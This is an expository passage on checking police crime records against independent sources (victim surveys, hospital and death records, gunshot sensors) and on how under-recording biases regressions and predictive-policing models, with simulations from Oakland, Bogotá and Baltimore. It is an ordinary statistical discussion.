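Auditors who listen to recorded calls learn only what the police did with crimes reported to them. To check police figures against the crimes that occurred, researchers need a count of the same events that doesn't depend on the police. They have used surveys, hospital records, death certificates and microphones that detect gunfire.

Each of these sources misses crimes too. Suppose one captures a share c of the N crimes that take place. Dividing the police count by it gives p/c instead of the recorded share p, and comparing that ratio between two years or places, A and B, gives

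(p_A / p_B) ÷ (c_A / c_B)

This equals the true difference in the recorded share only if the second source captures about the same share of crime in both. A source that misses many crimes but captures a steady share can therefore be more reliable for this comparison than a fuller one whose coverage changes.

### The fall in violence from 2024 to 2025

The FBI estimates that US police recorded 9.3% fewer violent crimes in 2025 than in 2024. In the victim survey, the NCVS, the rate of serious violence (rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault) fell by 25%, from 9.9 to 7.4 per 1,000 people aged 12 or over. Both survey figures come from the new questionnaire, so a change in questions doesn't explain the drop.

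If the 9.3% fall in police records and the 25% fall in the independent count are both accurate, police records showed less than half of the improvement, and the share of serious violence that police recorded rose by about a fifth (0.907 / 0.75 = 1.21). For example, a recorded share of 40% in 2024 would have risen to about 48% in 2025.

The survey is too imprecise to establish this. Truman and Tapp give standard errors of 1.00 for the 2024 rate of 9.9 and 0.52 for the 2025 rate of 7.4, or 10.1% and 7.0% of the rates. The ratio of the two rates therefore has a relative standard error of about 12.3% (the square root of 0.101² + 0.070²). The logarithm of that ratio is −0.291, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.532 to −0.050, so serious violence could have fallen by anywhere from about 5% to 41%.

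The police figure is inside that range. At one end of the range, the recorded share fell by about 5%, and at the other it rose by more than half. If true violence had fallen as much as recorded violence, chance would produce a gap this wide about once in eight comparisons. This calculation treats the two years as separate samples, but many households took part in both, so the real range may be somewhat narrower.

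Asher pointed out that the survey shows a bigger drop than the FBI data for every type of crime, before allowing for the margin of error. These are the falls in the estimated number of crimes:

| Offence | Survey (%) | FBI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 12 | 7.6 |
| Robbery | 28 | 18.5 |
| Aggravated assault | 30 | 7.2 |
| Burglary | 25 | 15.8 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 29 | 22.7 |
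| Other theft | 18 | 9.8 |

All six gaps run in the same direction, but their errors may not be independent. The same households supply all six survey figures, and anything that lowered the 2025 count in general would lower every row. If the errors were independent, all six would fall on the same side by chance only about once in 32 times.

The interviews lost in October and November 2025 may have slightly lowered the survey's figure for violence. They would have covered crimes from April to October, and BJS made up for them by raising the weight of the other interviews in that half of the year by 50%. Those other interviews cover slightly fewer summer months, when violence is more common, but even if violence ran 20% higher in summer, the loss would lower the half-year figure by less than 1%. The drop in the response rate from 49% to 41% could matter more. If crime victims were more likely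 than others to stop answering, the survey would show a fall in crime that did not happen.

Timing does not explain the gap either. The survey covers slightly earlier periods than the FBI data, and the FBI's violent crime rate fell by 4.9% from 2023 to 2024, half as much as in the following year. The earlier dates should therefore make the survey's fall slightly smaller.

### Ten years of the two US series

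A longer comparison shows how much the two sources differ in ordinary years. Remrey and Tinney (2026), in *The Nation’s Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, set the old-form survey rates for serious violence beside national estimates from police records. All the rates here are per 1,000 people, and the last column divides the police rate by the survey rate for crimes known to police:

| Year | Survey, all | Survey, known to police | Police records | Police ÷ known to police |
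|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.00 |
| 2018 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.86 |
| 2020 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 1.36 |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.31 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.85 |
| 2024 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 0.70 |

If both sources covered the same crimes, the last column would estimate the recording rate q, which cannot exceed 1. On that assumption, police recorded 136% of the serious violence they heard about in 2020 and 70% in 2024. Sampling error cannot account for either figure, because the police rate lies outside the survey's 95% confidence interval in both years.

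Differences in coverage explain part of this. Police records include homicides and violence against groups that the survey leaves out, which raises the last column, but should do so by a similar amount every year. Differences in classification can lower it, because BJS may use a victim's description to class an incident as aggravated assault when an officer recorded it as simple assault.

Property crime rates from the two sources also can't be compared directly, because the survey gives crimes per 1,000 households and the police estimates give them per 1,000 people. In 2024 the survey had 29.8 thefts and burglaries known to police per 1,000 households, and police records had 17.9 per 1,000 people. With about 2.6 people to a household, the survey's figure comes to 11.7 per 1,000 people, so the police figure is about one and a half times as high, partly because it includes crimes against businesses.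 Comparing the unadjusted rates would wrongly suggest that officers discarded 40% of reports.

The survey and the FBI data differed most between 2021 and 2022, when the survey showed a 75% rise in serious violence and the FBI first reported a 2% fall in violent crime. Lauritsen and Lopez (2025), in *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, attribute part of the gap to the survey counting incidents by the year of the interview. Violence rose in the second half of 2021, and many victims did not describe it to an interviewer until 2022. When the researchers counted incidents by the year they happened, the 2021 rate was about 30% higher. Changing only the 2021 rate would cut the 75% rise to about 35%.

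The FBI also revised its figures later, without explaining why, and its current series shows violent crime rising by about 5% between the same two years. Both the original fall and the revised rise are uncertain because they are measured from 2021, when too few agencies had moved to NIBRS for a reliable estimate.

Police and survey data agree much better over decades. Both show serious violence, burglary and vehicle theft well below their levels of the early 1990s. Lauritsen and Lopez found that since 2000, the police rate for serious violence has not differed significantly for any sustained period from the survey rate for such crimes known to police. Before that, the share that police recorded seems to have drifted. They cite an analysis that attributes part of the rise in recorded violence between 1973 and 1992 to police becoming more productive at recording it.

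Even over the long run, police have recorded more vehicle thefts than survey respondents have described. Stolen company vehicles can't be the main reason, since about 90% of the victims in the 2023 NIBRS data were individuals. The old questionnaire probably missed some thefts that the new one picks up.

### A survey that counts fewer crimes than the police

In England and Wales, the survey count of violence has fallen below the police count. *Conflicting trends in violent crime* (2025) compares the two for 2022/23, matching their definitions as closely as possible. Police recorded 1,293,402 violent crimes of the matched kinds. The survey estimate was 998,038, and victims said the police knew of 40.9% of these, or about 408,000. The police count was therefore more than three times the survey estimate of violent crimes known to police.

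Over-recording is far too small to explain this, since the inspectors found surplus entries of only about 2%. The survey must miss a lot of violence that the police learn about, probably including assaults by partners that victims hide from an interviewer and assaults on people who do not live in ordinary households.

For the English data, the usual correction divides the police count by 40.9%, which gives 3.16 million violent crimes, about three times the survey's own figure of 1 million. If the survey mostly misses violence that the police know about, then 40.9% is too low and 3.16 million is too high. Both sources are incomplete, so the true number could be above either count, and neither can be used as the standard for judging the other.

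### Simulated maps of one city

National surveys have too few respondents to check police records street by street, so Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton (2021), in *The accuracy of crime statistics*, simulated a city in which they knew every crime.

Researchers used the 2011 census to generate 503,127 artificial residents of Manchester, matching the mix of age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment in each small area. They then fitted statistical models to 46,031 interviews from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, one set to predict how many crimes a person suffers and another to predict whether the police find out. They used the models to assign crimes to the artificial residents and mark each crime as known or unknown to police. After removing crimes more than 15 minutes' walk from the victim's home, they counted the remaining 452,604 in areas of four sizes.

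At every area size, police were unaware of 62.2% of crimes in the average area, but the spread around that average depended heavily on size. The last column of the table is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce if every crime had the same 37.8% probability of reaching the police. For areas with n crimes, this is the square root of 0.622 × 0.378 / n.

| Type of area | Number of areas | Crimes per area | Unknown to police, lowest to highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Chance alone (points) |
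|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output area | 1,530 | 296 | 48.7 to 74.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Lower super output area | 282 | 1,605 | 57.2 to 65.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Middle super output area | 57 | 7,940 | 60.7 to 64.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ward | 32 | 14,144 | 61.3 to 63.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The share of crimes known to police ranged from 25.9% to 51.3% across output areas, which are a few streets with about 330 residents. If the areas at the two extremes had equal crime, one would show about twice as much as the other on a police map. Between the two most extreme wards, the difference was only 6%. The share known to police varied most for thefts other than burglary, from none in one output area to all in another.

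Reporting rates differ less between larger areas for two reasons. Chance matters less as the number of crimes grows, and larger areas tend to have more similar mixes of people. If students report 25% of crimes and pensioners report 50%, the rate on a street of pensioners is twice that on a street of students, but two wards that each contain both kinds of street may both have rates near 37%. Some differences remain because similar people also cluster in the same districts, and a ward full of students will have a low reporting rate however large it is.

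Most of the spread between output areas in this simulation is chance, which changes from year to year and averages out in maps built from long periods, unlike a lasting difference in willingness to report. Predictive models, though, often use short periods as well as small areas. A month's data would contain about 25 crimes per output area, and chance alone would give a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. If two areas had the same amount of crime, but one was a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, that month's records would show 70% more crime in the first.

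The simulation probably understates the lasting differences. Its reporting models use only eight characteristics of victims and areas, all with weak effects, so nearly every group in the artificial city reports at a similar rate. It leaves out how residents of a particular estate regard the police and how officers record the crimes reported to them. The simulation also matched actual police records only moderately. Across lower super output areas, the rank correlation between simulated crimes known to police and Greater Manchester Police's records was 0.41 for all crime and 0.12 for vehicle crime. The researchers could not test output areas because locations in the published police data are deliberately blurred.

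Real data suggest that large areas can differ widely. Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models*, compared police and survey counts of residential burglary, vehicle theft and bicycle theft for 42 police force areas, which average 1.3 million people. Police had recorded 34.7% of the survey's crimes on average, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points across forces, compared with 0.6 points between Manchester's simulated wards. With about 1,100 respondents per force, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 3.7 points, so the real spread may be about 6 points. Forces also differ in how they record crime, whereas one force records for all of Manchester.

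*Estimating Crime in Place*, by Cernat, Buil-Gil and colleagues, compared police records in Barcelona with a city survey from 2015 to 2020 that asked victims where each crime had happened. The distribution of crimes across 73 neighbourhoods was very similar in the two sources. Police maps may be adequate at that scale, but the neighbourhoods average roughly 22,000 people, far more than the cells in a hot spot map.

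Police records can still show very large differences in crime between small places, despite uneven reporting. Buil-Gil and colleagues cite a study of Minneapolis in which 2.5% of addresses generated half of all crime calls. Those addresses averaged 39 times as many calls as the city's other addresses, and no plausible difference in reporting could account for that. But a difference in reporting could easily reverse the order of two addresses whose call counts differ by a third, and a department that has patrols for only twenty places has to choose between addresses that close. Zeng, Moretti and Buil-Gil (2021) warned police in Manchester that such choices may favour places where residents are more willing to report over places with more crime.

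### Hospital and death records

Emergency departments treat assault victims whether or not they have called the police. In the Cardiff Model, developed at Cardiff University, hospitals share anonymised details of violent injuries with local agencies, which map them together with police data. *Matching study using health and police datasets for characterising interpersonal violence*, which made a similar comparison in the South African township of Khayelitsha, summarises the Cardiff finding that police were unaware of half to two-thirds of the violence that led to hospital treatment there. Researchers elsewhere in Britain and in the United States have found much the same. Patients said they did not go to the police because they feared reprisals, did not want their own conduct investigated, or expected no useful action.

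The low share found in the hospital studies is surprising because injuries that need hospital treatment should be more likely to come to police attention. In the US survey, police learned of 60% of violent crimes with an injury. One explanation is that the hospital studies look for each case in police records, so they measure the share of cases recorded, not the share reported. If victims reported 60% of cases and officers recorded 67% of those, the rate English inspectors found for violence in 2014, the records would contain 40%, which is within the Cardiff range. This calculation combines figures from two countries, so it is only a plausibility check. Another explanation is that people who avoid the police also avoid survey interviewers but still go to hospital when they are injured.

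Hospital data also have gaps. They include only injuries serious enough for treatment, so they omit threats and most robberies. A patient can tell the nurse that he fell, perhaps out of the same fear that keeps him from going to the police. Some victims treat themselves or go to a hospital in another district. If these habits vary between neighbourhoods, so does c, the share of violence that the hospital captures.

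Different definitions can also inflate the gap. Farooq, Majeed and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in Reporting of Violence and Deliberate Self Harm Related Injuries*, linked police and hospital records in Rawalpindi, Pakistan. They found 1,016 victims who had reported to the police and 3,012 in the hospital data. Even if all 1,016 had also gone to the hospital, police would have known of only about 34% of the patients. But the figures include people who had harmed themselves, whom a study of crime would leave out.

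Hospital records are most useful for checking whether a pattern in police data also appears where the police had no influence. Police record more violence in poor districts, and critics have asked how much of that reflects heavier policing. *Demographic and socioeconomic inequalities in the risk of emergency hospital admission* found the same pattern in Welsh hospital admissions between 2007 and 2014, with substantially higher rates in the most deprived fifth of areas among people in their twenties, thirties and early forties. At least part of the difference is therefore real, because heavier policing cannot create hospital admissions for stab wounds or broken jaws.

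Such checks should become easier in Britain. All emergency departments in England and Wales now collect the Cardiff data, according to *Self-harm and Violence Presenting to Emergency Care Registry (SAVER) project*. A 2022 legal duty also requires health services to share information on violent injuries.

Death certificates provide a second count of homicides. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues compared them with police figures for 48 US states in 2019 and found that the police count averaged 89.3% of the death certificate count, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between states. That is a large spread for the crime that police are least likely to miss. Some of it arises because death certificate data assign each death to the county where the victim lived, and some because police agencies send the FBI incomplete data. In small states, a few killings can change the ratio substantially.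 States in the middle of a homicide ranking are likely to change places when the source changes.

### Gunshot sensors and emergency calls

In *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, Carr and Doleac (2016) checked whether each incident detected by ShotSpotter, a commercial gunshot sensor system, in Washington, D.C., and Oakland, California, was followed by a 911 call or a crime report. Only 12% of incidents led to a 911 call about gunshots, and 2% to 7% led to a report of an assault with a dangerous weapon.

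The 2 to 7% does not mean that police missed more than 90% of gun assaults, because people also fire guns into the air, at signs or by accident, and nobody knows how many detected shots had a victim. The 12% is closer to a reporting rate, but it depends on the sensors being right. If a share f of alerts come from fireworks or backfiring engines, and nobody reports those as gunfire, the true figure is 0.12 / (1 − f), which is 16% if a quarter of alerts are false and 24% if half are.

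The size of f is unknown. VerBruggen (2025), in a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that few alerts can be shown to be wrong, but that in many cases officers find no evidence of a shot, whether or not there was one. Matching alerts to calls is also difficult. In Chicago and Kansas City, the alert and call locations for the same gunfire were more than a block apart in over a quarter of cases. A strict matching rule would treat some of those calls as missing and understate how often residents report gunfire.

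The placement of gunshot sensors limits comparisons across a city. In Washington, at least 43% of alerts since 2014 came from Ward 8 and about 32% from Ward 7, while Ward 3 had 0%, according to the Investigative Reporting Workshop, a non-profit newsroom. The police choose the sites and say they pick the areas with the most gun violence. VerBruggen agrees that sensors seem to be in the most violent areas, which are disproportionately home to minorities. A map of alerts therefore shows gunfire only where police expected it, and a ward with 0% of alerts may have had no gunfire or no sensors.

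Gunshot sensors detect shots whether or not anyone calls the police, but the choice of neighbourhoods to cover still depends on callers, because police learned where gun violence was largely from earlier calls and reports. This weakens the claim that sensor data are independent of police data. A neighbourhood whose residents never phone about gunfire is less likely to get the sensors that would reveal the unreported shots. Sensor data are safest for comparing one covered area with itself over time, provided the network doesn't change, or for comparing covered areas with each other.

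### What under-recording does to a regression

Researchers often use police data to ask why crime differs between places, and their main tool is regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others fixed. Writing the recorded count as a product shows when under-recording spoils the answer. Since R = p × N,

log R = log N + log p

so the logarithm of the recorded share becomes an error added to the logarithm of true crime. Suppose true crime depends on some factor X according to log N = a + bX + e, where e stands for everything else. A researcher who has only the records is fitting

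log R = a + bX + (e + log p)

and will on average estimate b + d, where d is the slope of log p on X, or how fast the recorded share changes as X does.

If police record 40% of crime everywhere, log p is the same for every place, so it shifts the constant a but does not affect b. If the recorded share varies between places for reasons unrelated to X, d is zero, and the estimate of b is less precise but still right on average. The estimate is biased when the recorded share rises or falls with X.

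In the victim survey, people in cities reported violence to the police less often than people in the countryside. Even if police recorded reported violence equally well in both areas, the reporting rates for 2020 to 2023 would make a regression on police counts understate city violence relative to rural violence by 25%. Adding more towns to the dataset would narrow the margin of error but leave this bias in place.

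Under-recording biases a regression on raw crime rates even when the recorded share, p, is the same everywhere. Suppose each extra point of unemployment adds two burglaries per 1,000 people and police record 40% of burglaries. The regression would put the effect at 0.8. If the rates are logged, the result is a percentage change, so the 40% cancels out. Small areas with no recorded crime can't be logged, but a Poisson regression, which models counts directly, has the same advantage and accepts zeros. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues looked at 100 articles in a leading criminology journal that mentioned the FBI's data. Of the 40 that used police rates as the outcome, nine used raw rates in an ordinary linear model.

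Police data are harder to use as an explanatory variable, for example in a study of whether crime makes people worry. If police record 40% of crime, each recorded crime stands for 2.5 real ones and appears to have 2.5 times the effect. Random differences in recording do the opposite, because noise in an explanatory variable makes its effect look smaller. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues simulated both kinds of error 10,000 times in survey data on property crime, worry and perceived disorder. With a 40% recording rate, the raw data overstated the effect of crime on worry by up to 100%, while logged data understated it by around 20%. The estimated effect of disorder was at least 10% too large, although they had added no error to the disorder measure. A study that uses police crime rates only as a control can therefore misjudge the effect of poverty or policing.

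Their simulations assume that recording errors are unrelated to the other factors in the model, so d is zero. Differential under-reporting breaks that assumption. Taking logs doesn't help a researcher studying immigration enforcement, for instance, when enforcement itself changes how often victims call. In *Exploring the Impact of Measurement Error in Police Recorded Crime Rates*, Pina Sanchez, Brunton-Smith and Buil-Gil (2023) offer a free R package, rcme, that researchers can use to see how much their results would change under different assumed errors.

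### When more police seem to mean more crime

Police force size is the best-known example of an X that is correlated with the recorded share. For decades, studies of US cities found no clear sign that more police meant less crime. One suspected reason was that having more officers makes people more likely to report crimes and departments more likely to record them. Levitt (1998), in *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police*, tried to measure that effect. In the notation above, X is the logarithm of officers per head, b is the true effect on crime and d is the effect on the recorded share.

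He estimated d in three ways. The first compared reporting rates across 26 cities that the Justice Department surveyed in the early 1970s, and the second compared city-size groups in the national survey from 1973 to 1991. The third used only police records from 59 large cities and relied on the fact that police learn of almost every murder. If extra officers cut murder and robbery by the same proportion but also raise the recorded share of robberies, the ratio of recorded robberies to murders will rise with the size of the force.

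Of the 30 estimates, 28 were positive but only nine were statistically significant. The median estimate was 0.12, so 10% more officers would raise recorded crime by a little over 1% even if actual crime did not change. In a typical large city, each additional officer added about five serious crimes to police records per year.

If the true effect b were −0.3, the records would show −0.18, and an evaluator would miss two-fifths of the benefit. If b were −0.10, the records would show +0.02, and hiring police would appear to increase crime. Levitt concluded that the bias is too small to explain why so many earlier studies found no effect, but large enough to matter when a city weighs the cost of hiring. He estimated the social cost of the five extra recorded crimes at about $20,000, which a simple evaluation would leave out of an officer's benefits.

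The murder-ratio method gave the largest estimates, including 0.44 for rape and 0.40 for burglary, but −0.01 for vehicle theft, which owners already report for insurance. It is also the only one of the three methods that captures police recording as well as victims' reporting, so Levitt suspected that larger forces record more of the crimes reported to them. The estimates would be too high if extra officers prevent murders more effectively than other crimes, and too low if they prevent murders less effectively. Adding arrest rates to the models barely changed the results, which suggests that people report more because officers are easier to reach, not because they expect an arrest.

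## Simulations: what predictive models learn from incomplete records

A police department can check a crime-prediction model's forecasts against later police records. However, residents' reports and officers' discoveries shape both the forecasts and the records, so a model could pass this check by predicting where police will record crime rather than where crime occurs. Because no independent count covers every crime on even a few streets, researchers test the models in simulated cities. They generate every crime, decide which ones reach the police, train the model on those and compare its forecasts with the full set.

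Simulations can show how a model responds to a given gap in the records, but researchers still have to assume how large the gap is and what officers do when the software sends them somewhere.

### A background rate and a temporary rise

The best-known hot spot software comes from PredPol, an American company. It uses a self-exciting point process, a kind of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The reasoning is that burglars often return to the same streets and gang attacks can provoke revenge, so a crime makes another one nearby more likely for a while. The software divides a city into small cells and estimates a crime rate for each. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, a dissertation on policing algorithms, gives the published formula for cell n at time t:

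λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_n is the background rate, the cell's usual level of crime. The sum runs over all earlier recorded crimes in the cell, each at time t_i. Each recorded crime adds a temporary rise that starts at θω and fades at a rate set by ω. That rise adds up to θ crimes in total, so with θ = 0.3, ten recorded burglaries increase the predicted number of later burglaries by three.

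Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.10 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3, and the rise after a recorded burglary halves every week. A recorded burglary raises the estimate to 0.13 a day, and a week later it has fallen to 0.115. The cells with the highest estimates become the next day's hot spots.

Only recorded crimes enter the formula. An unreported burglary adds nothing to the temporary rise, and a street where few people call the police gets a low background rate. In the notation used earlier, the model forecasts p × N, the crimes that will reach the database, and has no term to separate p from N. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the objection that the model works for earthquakes because "you have seismographs everywhere", while police officers are only in some places.

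### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because they could estimate its true pattern from a health survey. They built an artificial population with Oakland's demographic make-up and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

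Estimated drug use was spread across Oakland and mostly followed population density. Drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

The researchers then produced a forecast for every day of 2011 and counted how often the algorithm flagged each cell. It mostly flagged places where the police already had many drug records. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across races. In Oakland, the locations of past records were enough to produce this gap, even though the algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. PredPol has presented the absence of race data as a safeguard for civil rights.

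Lum and Isaac then let simulated patrols change the records. They assumed that officers find more crime where the software sends them, so they raised the number of crimes observed in flagged cells by 20% each day. When they fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm, its forecasts concentrated increasingly on the cells it had already flagged.

The 20% increase in records was assumed, not measured. The simulation calculates it as a fixed fraction of the crimes in the original data, which also limits the feedback loop. A cell flagged every day would gain about 20% more records, which helps it stay at the top of the ranking, but the increase doesn't compound.

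Critics objected that the survey shows where drug users live, not where they use or sell drugs. Lum, who worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the incidents were for possession. The remaining 35% include dealing, which may well cluster on a few streets, but dealing can't explain much of a 200-fold gap. Even if the possession incidents were spread evenly over the city and all the others fell inside the two clusters, the clusters would have to cover less than 0.3% of Oakland to have 200 times the density of incidents found elsewhere.

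### How one district ends up with every patrol

The extra crime in Oakland was an input to the simulation. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved mathematically that a feedback loop arises whenever a department sends patrols to the places where it has recorded crime and those patrols produce the records.

Their model is an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two districts, East and West, and one patrol. The urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in East and a black ball for each one recorded in West. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officers find a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls, s, is therefore both East's share of the records and the chance that the patrol goes to East.

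Let h_E be East's hit rate, the chance that a patrol there finds a crime, and h_W the hit rate in West. On an average day East gains s × h_E records and West gains (1 − s) × h_W, so East's share of the new records is

s h_E / (s h_E + (1 − s) h_W)

If the two hit rates are equal, this expression reduces to s, so new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones. If past enforcement left East with 80% of the records, East will keep getting about 80% of the patrols, and no one will be able to tell from the data that the two districts have the same amount of crime.

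If East's hit rate is even slightly higher, its share of new records is always larger than its share of existing ones. With hit rates of 11% in East and 10% in West, the figures are:

| East's share of existing records (%) | East's share of new records (%) |
|---|---|
| 50.0 | 52.4 |
| 52.4 | 54.8 |
| 60.0 | 62.3 |
| 75.0 | 76.7 |
| 90.0 | 90.8 |

If patrols were divided in proportion to crime, East would get 52.4% of them. At that point, East gets more of the patrols and each patrol there is also more likely to find something, so East's higher crime rate enters the records twice. East's share therefore keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it reaches 100% in the long run.

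East's share can grow very slowly. In the urn, East's records grow roughly in proportion to West's records raised to the power h_E / h_W, which is 1.1 for hit rates of 11% and 10%. Starting from 100 records each, East would reach a 60% share only after about 14,000 records in total, and two thirds after about 300,000. If East's hit rate were double West's, East would have 90% after about 9,000 records. The correct split is unstable even at 11% against 10%, but a city with so small a difference might not notice any drift for years.

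The rules for training and patrolling can make the drift much faster. If the department retrains the model every six months on only the records from those six months, the ratio of East's records to West's rises by 10% each time, and East goes from half the patrols to 90% of them in about 12 years. If the department instead sends every patrol to whichever district has more records, a count of eleven to ten after one round would send all the patrols to East, and West would never produce another record. Hot spot software is closer to the second rule, since it flags only the top-ranked cells.

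Calls from residents slow the process because they arrive wherever the patrol is. Suppose that for every 1,000 patrols, residents' calls add 55 records in East and 50 in West, on top of what officers find. East's share then settles where its share of new records equals its share of old ones:

s = (55 + 110s) / (55 + 110s + 50 + 100(1 − s))

The solution is about 54.7%, two points above the correct split and far from 100%. Ensign and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that reported crimes weaken the feedback but do not remove it. Calls from residents help only if people in both districts report crime at similar rates. If people in West call less often, the calls shift patrols towards East.

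Ensign and colleagues propose leaving some discovered crimes out of the training data, with a larger share left out where there were more patrols. When officers find a crime in East, the department adds it to the model's data with probability 1 − s, and when they find one in West, with probability s. East then gains s × h_E × (1 − s) records a day and West gains (1 − s) × h_W × s. The factor s(1 − s) appears in both, so the new records arrive in the ratio h_E to h_W, or 11 to 10, and East's share converges to 52.4%. The department needs only a log of where its patrols went. But the method assumes that hit rates reflect crime. If officers in East stop more people per shift than officers in West, East's hit rate will be higher for the same amount of drug use, and the corrected data will still overstate East's crime.

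### The vendors' reply

PredPol has answered that its system does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said its models covered property and violent crime and relied on victims' reports. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) described both replies and built a different kind of simulation in response.

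The companies' objection is reasonable. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that the Oakland study also did not examine forecasts that PredPol had delivered to a police force. Burglary records come mostly from victims' calls, so a feedback loop driven by crimes that officers discover would be weak in a burglary model.

The denial is weaker for drug crime. According to Isaac, PredPol's lobbyist told the San Francisco police in emails from 2012 and 2013 that the company could predict drug crime, along with burglary, theft, robbery and assault. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, also asked for drug crime forecasts in a contest it announced in 2016. Lum answered more generally that a model will reproduce any unevenness in its records, whether officers or callers caused it.

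### Victims' reports in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested that claim with a model trained only on victims' reports. They needed reporting rates for different parts of one city, which are rare, and found them in a survey by the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia. In the survey, about 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts say whether they have been victims of a crime that year and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, depending on the district, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

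The researchers simulated six years of crime using a self-exciting process with 14 centres spread over the map. They then deleted crimes at random until each district had the number implied by its population and victimisation rate, divided by 40 to save computing time. They treated the remaining crimes as the true crimes. To simulate the crimes known to police, they kept each true crime with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate. They trained one copy of the model on all the true crimes and another on the reported ones, using about four years of data. On each of 189 days, each copy then picked the 50 one-kilometre grid squares with the highest forecasts. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

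The model trained on all the crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district, so the method worked. The model trained only on reported crimes shifted hot spots from districts where few victims report to districts where many do. In Usaquén, which has the lowest reporting rate, it predicted on average only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy it predicted 126.1%, or 3.3 too many a day. It also predicted too many in Puente Aranda and Antonio Nariño, and too few in Rafael Uribe Uribe and Engativá.

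Four of the districts show how the survey rates produce this. The numbers of victims and reports follow from the survey's rates and each district's population. The last column is the lowest true crime rate, in simulated crimes per cell per day, at which the model trained on reports would flag a cell there:

| District | Victims (%) | Reporting rate (%) | Victims in six months | Victims who reported | True crime needed for a hot spot |
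|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 13 | 28 | 141,500 | 39,600 | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 14 | 32 | 36,200 | 11,600 | 0.32 |
| Usaquén | 18 | 13 | 90,400 | 11,700 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12 | 15 | 44,900 | 6,700 | 0.73 |

Although Rafael Uribe Uribe had 24% more victims than Puente Aranda, Puente Aranda had 72% more reports. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the model to flag it. When the data included all crimes, the threshold was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots.

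Akpinar and colleagues repeated the test with a simple moving average of past counts in each cell and found similar disparities, so the choice of model mattered much less than the missing reports. They also divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate, but this helped only partly.

The errors did not follow district wealth. Reporting rates are low both in Usaquén, one of the richest districts in Bogotá, and in the poor district of Ciudad Bolívar (17%). The districts with too many predicted hot spots included middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Kennedy. This agrees with the US victim survey, in which reporting has no consistent relationship with income.

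The simulation treats the survey's estimated reporting rates as exact. If the 10,000 respondents were divided equally among the 19 districts, each district would have about 530, including about 66 victims. Chance alone would then give the 19 rates a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation is 6. The true rates may therefore have a standard deviation of only about 3 points, in which case the simulation correctly shows how hot spots move but exaggerates how far they do so in Bogotá. The simulation also applies the rates to crimes committed in each district, although the survey records where victims live.

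### An error that stays the same size

The invented districts A and B from the beginning show that incomplete records can skew patrols even without a feedback loop. A department that divides patrols in proportion to its recorded burglaries sends 56% of them to A, which has only 40% of the actual burglaries. For every 100 actual burglaries, A gets 5.6% of the department's patrols and B gets 2.9%.

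If the patrols neither find nor prevent any burglaries, victims report at their usual rates the next year, the police again record 540 burglaries in A and 420 in B, and the model again recommends a 56 to 44 split. The split stays equally wrong each year, whereas in the urn it grows more extreme. Ten years of records would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias. The remedy that works in the urn does not help here, because the number of records does not depend on where the patrols went.

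The forecast would look very accurate throughout if the department checked it against its own records, because the model correctly predicts that 56% of next year's recorded burglaries will be in A.

### Eight settings in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared predictive software with the simpler hot spot maps that police would probably use without it. The study used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols starting in January 2019.

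They compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of kernel density estimation, a method that places a small hill at the location of each past crime and adds the hills up into a map. One version used the last month of crime, and the other used a longer history that covered about a year at the start. The eight settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all types of crime or only aggravated assault, and only discovered crimes or both discovered and reported crimes. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, and the detected crimes were added to the next day's data.

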